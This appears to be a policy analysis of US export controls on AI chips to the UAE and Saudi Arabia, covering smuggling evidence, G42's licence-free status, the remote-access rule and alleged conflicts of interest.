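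The Bureau of Industry and Security has put companies in the UAE on the Entity List. Its *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) announced 80 additions from China, the UAE, South Africa, Iran, Taiwan and elsewhere. In October 2025, its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 29 entries, with 19 in China, nine in Turkey and one in the UAE.

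These additions are poor evidence about AI chips. The Entity List covers every kind of controlled good, and BIS can list a company for helping Iran's drone makers as well as for supplying a Chinese data centre. The title of the March announcement refers to Chinese AI, but some of the companies in it may not have dealt in AI chips. An Emirati listing should count as a chip case only if BIS's stated reason for it involves AI chips. BIS gave such a reason for Megaspeed and the six companies listed with it, none of which is in the Gulf.

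Dubai's role in other trades can be misleading in the same way. David Rybicki, an export-control lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that controlled technology typically goes from the United States to a country such as Turkey, the UAE or the Maldives, and from there to Russia or China. He was describing controlled goods in general, which include the cheap electronic parts that end up in Russian weapons. A trader can easily send a box of those parts through a Dubai free zone. Moving hundreds of AI servers takes far more money, and the sellers are more likely to ask where the machines will run. Still, the freight companies and shell firms that handle electronic parts could also handle AI servers, so Dubai's record is a reason to watch AI shipments there closely.

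Nobody appears to have compared the server exports to China in UAE customs data with the server imports from the UAE in Chinese customs data. A large mismatch might point to smuggling, but the comparison might also reveal little. If China records imports by country of origin, a server built in Taiwan and smuggled through Dubai would appear in Chinese data as Taiwanese, so the two countries' figures could match even if many servers were smuggled through Dubai.

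### Nvidia's denials

Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*, published after the Super Micro charges, reported that chip companies had spent years denying that large-scale smuggling was happening and that the White House had also played it down. Nvidia responded to the charges by saying that diverting its systems was "a losing proposition" because it would not service or support them. The lack of support may reduce a smuggled server's value, but Chinese buyers have still paid well above the normal price for such machines.

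By December 2026 Huang had changed his position. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the Senate Banking Committee. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public with earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion to China. Huang denied lying and said he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

In his written testimony, Huang made the narrower claim that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing chips on to China or would do so (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). This could be true even if smugglers had moved hundreds of thousands of chips, because they deceive the seller. Hsu's guilty plea refutes any general denial that smuggling happens, but it does not show that Nvidia knew about it. Whether Nvidia checked its customers carefully enough is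 a separate question, and US officials reportedly found gaps in those checks in October 2026 (Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

This history should make people cautious about relying on a lack of evidence from the Gulf. Industry representatives were making the same kind of argument about smuggling in general while Hsu was shipping chips. Huang also told senators that Nvidia had deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. If Gulf operators used it and US officials could see the results, they would have direct evidence of whether chips had been physically diverted from those sites.

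### Little diversion or little looking

BIS's penalties have grown quickly but are a poor guide to its work on AI chips. According to Gerut, the agency announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology going to China in the year to May 2026. Of that, $252 million came from a single settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment shipped through a Korean subsidiary. The Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026) reported in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* that, according to the joint statement on Megaspeed, 17 people had been charged under the Trump administration with smuggling chips, in six investigations.

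Congress gave BIS an extra $44 million to combat illicit exports. For the 2027 fiscal year, the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, which would double the workforce for export controls. Rybicki expects the agency to place agents in the UAE and other transshipment countries. There appears to be no public count of how often BIS has checked AI chips at Gulf data centres, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has searched and found nothing or has hardly searched.

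Epoch AI's median guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that 25% of diverted computing power has been discovered. If there had been three separate smuggling schemes in the Gulf, each with a 25% chance of discovery, the chance that all three stayed hidden would be 0.75³, or about 42%. With a 10% chance of discovery it would be 73%, and with an 80% chance it would be under 1%. This is only an illustration, because Epoch AI's figure covers all routes together and measures computing power, not the number of schemes. But it suggests that the absence of known Gulf cases is strong evidence against smuggling there only if someone has been looking carefully.

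Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 89% of the computing power in Epoch AI's database, and neither has produced a conviction. Discovering one Gulf scheme of that size would greatly increase the Gulf's share of known smuggling. Epoch AI's central estimate of total smuggling is more than twice the amount in its database, so over half of the estimated total has no publicly known route. Some of those chips could have gone through the Gulf, but the estimate is not evidence that any did.

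Investigations are also slow. More than a year passed between the start of the Megaspeed investigation and the company's listing, and Rybicki told Gerut that most export cases take years. The largest publicised approvals for the UAE and Saudi Arabia date from October and November 2025. Epoch AI's count stops at the end of that year, so chips sold under those approvals had at most three months to be delivered, diverted and noticed.

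There are also reasons to think that the Gulf really has seen less smuggling. The Southeast Asian schemes relied on countries where an ordinary buyer needed no licence, whereas sales to the Gulf required one from November 2023, which made it a worse choice for avoiding BIS. Restriction advocates can attribute the lower level of smuggling to licensing, while partnership advocates can attribute it to Gulf buyers being different from the front companies in the smuggling cases. The two explanations are hard to separate because almost all of the evidence predates July 2026, when Commerce lifted the licence requirement for approved Emirati buyers.

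## Licence-free chips for the UAE and the argument over risk

The United States was allowing large chip sales to the Gulf while investigators were tracing servers through Southeast Asia. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips, under unpublished security conditions. Less than eight months later, it let G42 buy advanced chips without a licence.

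### The decisions of November 2025 and July 2026

The November authorisation was small compared with what the two governments had in mind for the UAE. Soliman estimates that a one-gigawatt site needs roughly 500,000 chips, so the 35,000 chips authorised would fill about 7% of one. He valued the approval mainly as a precedent for bigger sales. According to Senate Banking Democrats, the UAE was expected to receive 500,000 advanced chips a year under a preliminary agreement of May 2025, with a fifth of them going to G42.

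On 10 July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences for the main Emirati buyers. It moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5, whose members get some of the most favourable treatment in the regulations (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). Freifeld reported that the UAE is the only country in A:5 that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes.

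BIS kept the licence requirement for chips going to the UAE but exempted particular recipients. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* calls the treatment of advanced computing a carve-out and disputes some press coverage that described AI hardware as licence-free for the whole country.

| Buyer | Licence for advanced chips? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
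| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud business | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Eight US companies operating in the UAE, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle | No | Covers their subsidiaries; no expiry date |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
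| Other Emirati companies | Yes | May apply to join the approved list |
| Humain and other Saudi buyers | Yes | The UAE's new status does not extend to Saudi Arabia |

The exemption applies only if the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the approved list. A supplier therefore cannot send servers to G42 without a licence if it knows that G42 will hand them to an unlisted Emirati firm. But BIS's regulations define an end user as someone abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods, so a cloud customer who never takes delivery probably doesn't count as one.

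Mattone (2026) points out in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that the rule sets no public cap on how many chips G42 can buy. The rule also contains no reporting duty specific to G42's chip purchases. The November 2025 conditions presumably still cover chips that G42 bought under that authorisation, and the two governments' agreement may add others. Outsiders cannot tell whether later purchases are subject to equally strict terms.

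Government officials had disagreed over licences for G42, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new regime would give officials no chance to have that debate.

### G42's deadline to become American

G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to become "U.S. companies". Under the Federal Register text, they can apply to keep their approved status if they miss the deadline, although Mattone writes that G42 must become American within nine months. The Commerce Secretary would have 30 days to decide on an application, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

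The rule does not define "US company". G42 has reportedly held talks about American investors taking a majority stake, which might satisfy the condition. A majority stake would give Americans control of shareholder votes, and moving the headquarters to the United States could bring more of the company's decisions within reach of US courts. Neither change would reveal who was renting the servers in Abu Dhabi. Advocates of restrictions would also want to know whether Sheikh Tahnoon remained chairman and how much influence he kept.

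Some controls still apply after approval, regardless of who owns G42. The July rule states that it "does not overcome" the licence requirements in part 744 of the export regulations, which depend on who will use a product and for what purpose. BIS added its remote-access control to part 744 four months later.

### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around its limits on shipping chips. According to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual.

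Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing a "significant" amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. BIS defines a significant amount as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP).

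TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate. To find it, multiply the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96 chips

A data centre could therefore let a Chinese company use up to 757 H100s without crossing the remote-access threshold. It would take fewer GB300s to cross it, because each is faster. BIS will consider licensing chips to China itself only if they rate below 21,000 TPP, as the H200 does, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. At 21,000 TPP each, 572 chips would cross the remote-access threshold. The GB300 rates well above 21,000, so fewer than 572 would be enough, which is less than 2% of the 35,000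 chips that G42 could buy under the November 2025 authorisation.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that share resources and balance work between them as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several such sites. If a data centre starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold after its chips have arrived, the operator needs a licence at that point. Centres that were already doing so when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

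The rule still leaves Chinese companies considerable room. TPP measures speed rather than total calculation, so a customer could run 757 H100s all year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications above the threshold case by case and can approve some of them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopping site or social network shows its users. The same chips could also train a language model, so an operator relying on this exemption would need to know what its customer was running.

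### How the rule applies in the Gulf

The remote-access control covers data centres "wherever located", including those in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Under the terms of the July rule, G42's approved status does not exempt it from this control. A supplier needs no licence to sell G42 10,000 chips for serving Microsoft, but it does need one if it knows that enough of those chips will serve a Chinese AI developer.

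In Saudi Arabia this control comes on top of the ordinary licence requirement, so BIS can write stricter terms into Humain's licences, such as a ban on all Chinese customers, including those who would use only 50 chips. G42 no longer needs a licence, so BIS cannot impose such a ban on it in the same way. Unless an unpublished agreement sets further limits, a Chinese company renting a small amount of computing power from G42 may face only BIS's older restrictions on military and weapons uses.

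The November rule singled out five countries for diversion risk, none of them in the Gulf. This is weak evidence that BIS considers the Gulf safe, because BIS had little reason to add Saudi Arabia or the UAE. Exports to Saudi Arabia already needed licences because the country is in Group D:4, and BIS had kept a separate licence requirement for unapproved buyers in the UAE.

### G42's past and the Gulf's Chinese partners

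In *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (2026), Elizabeth Dent, a senior fellow at the Washington Institute, argues that the Gulf is the next place where American AI technology is especially exposed. She worries that China could gain access to it through contractors, cloud customers or equipment connected to American systems, possibly without the Gulf partner's knowledge. She is unpersuaded by G42's public break with China and judges the company by whether outsiders can verify its operations, ownership and partnerships.

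Partnership advocates can reply that G42 has divested from China since the alleged missile transfer, and that Gannon's work reportedly eased American suspicion. But if G42 responds to pressure, the loss of licensing matters more, because licensing let BIS refuse the next shipment if it had concerns. Under the July rule, BIS would have to withdraw G42's approval or wait until April before it could refuse one.

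There is less public information about Humain. Dent says Saudi Arabia still works with both American and Chinese technology companies, which makes it harder for Riyadh to show that it can protect its data centres. In September 2026, a headline published with Al-Monitor's *China holds its ground in Middle East AI race* (2026) reported that Saudi Arabia had turned to the Chinese company MiniMax for an Arabic AI model.

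Such a deal is not diversion in itself. If MiniMax supplies a finished model and Saudi engineers run it, technology moves from China to Saudi Arabia. It would be more worrying if MiniMax's staff trained the model on American chips in Riyadh, because the company could learn from the work and might keep a copy. Anyone assessing the deal would need to know whose engineers had access to the cluster, how many chips they used and who kept the trained model.

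### Counting racks and checking customers

David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, argued that advanced AI servers are too big to smuggle unnoticed. They come in large, heavy racks that an inspector can count at the data centre. This is a good argument about physical diversion, but counting deters it only if inspections are frequent and the buyer expects a penalty. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites revealed missing processors but did not stop them from going missing.

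Counting racks does not detect remote access, and restriction advocates are right that remote access is harder to check. The November rule requires data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership, but an Emirati reseller with a nominee owner could still deceive an honest operator.

There is little published information about either channel in the Gulf. In the July rule, Commerce calls the UAE a regional leader in strategic trade control and says that BIS has an export control officer presence there. But it reports no data-centre inspections, and nobody appears to have publicly identified a Chinese company training models on the chips that Washington approved for G42 or Humain. Restriction advocates are therefore pointing to a weakness in the safeguards, and outsiders cannot see how well the safeguards that partnership advocates rely on are working.

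### Whether the conditions bind

Partnership advocates also argue that buyers who depend on American chips have strong reasons to obey American conditions. G42 plans to build a site that could eventually hold 2.5 million processors, according to Mattone, and it would need new chips for years. Microsoft, which has invested in G42 under a binding security agreement, has a reputation to protect. It has inside knowledge of G42, but it also has a commercial interest in the policy because it is one of the eight American companies on the approved list.

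Washington has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. In the November rule, Commerce says it will watch for such countries and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The UAE would lose a good deal if its status were lowered.

The threat deters violations only if Washington is willing to carry it out. The Commerce Department justified the UAE's promotion partly by citing the country's help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. An administration that values the relationship this much may hesitate to punish a violation, especially one it can handle privately.

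Soliman argues that Commerce should publish its security requirements because companies need certainty before they invest. Publication would also let advocates of restrictions compare the requirements with the risks they describe. Commerce could do this without releasing details that would help an intruder.

### The stake in World Liberty Financial

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, says the July decision also involves a conflict of interest. She told Freifeld that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, and that Commerce was now giving G42 licence-free chips despite reported concerns about diversion to China.

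The committee's Democratic staff described the deal in an earlier report on the family's business with the UAE. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly agreed to pay $500 million for the stake. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy, at least $31 million. Peng Xiao of G42 and the company's general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

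In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use its dollar-linked cryptocurrency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. Senate Banking Democrats list ten later policy actions that they say benefited the UAE, including the November 2025 chip authorisation, and write that these decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme.

The staff report relies largely on press investigations and includes no response from the people it accuses. The order of events cannot show that the money caused the decisions. Several of the ten actions, such as an arms sale and the pardon of Binance's founder, have nothing to do with chips. The Biden administration backed G42's partnership with Microsoft before anyone connected with Sheikh Tahnoon owned part of World Liberty, so there was a policy case for working with G42 that did not depend on the Trump family's finances.

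Official assurances that G42 is safe are less persuasive if the officials giving them answer to a president whose family has received money from G42's chairman. Independent inspections, or published findings from career officials, would make this conflict of interest matter less. The conflict has no direct bearing on whether chips have reached China.

### Huawei as the alternative

Advocates of partnership say that if the United States refuses to sell, Gulf states will buy from Huawei, and Washington will lose both the business and its influence over how they use the technology. Soliman wants American companies to serve Asia and Africa from Gulf data centres, and he thinks clear rules would encourage developing countries to choose American over Chinese technology.

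G42 replaced Huawei equipment to get American technology, which gives this argument some support. But Xiao's remark that Chinese suppliers were not leaders in the field suggests that Huawei was a poor substitute for what G42 wanted. A refusal would be much riskier if Huawei could now deliver hundreds of thousands of competitive chips to the Gulf.

Advocates of restrictions can support selling the same chips under individual licences, with published limits on Chinese customers and regular inspections, instead of a complete refusal. Saudi Arabia still buys under a licensing system, and G42 accepted that system in November 2025 and did not go back to Huawei. The threat of losing the Gulf to China is therefore a stronger argument for selling chips to G42 than for selling them without a licence.
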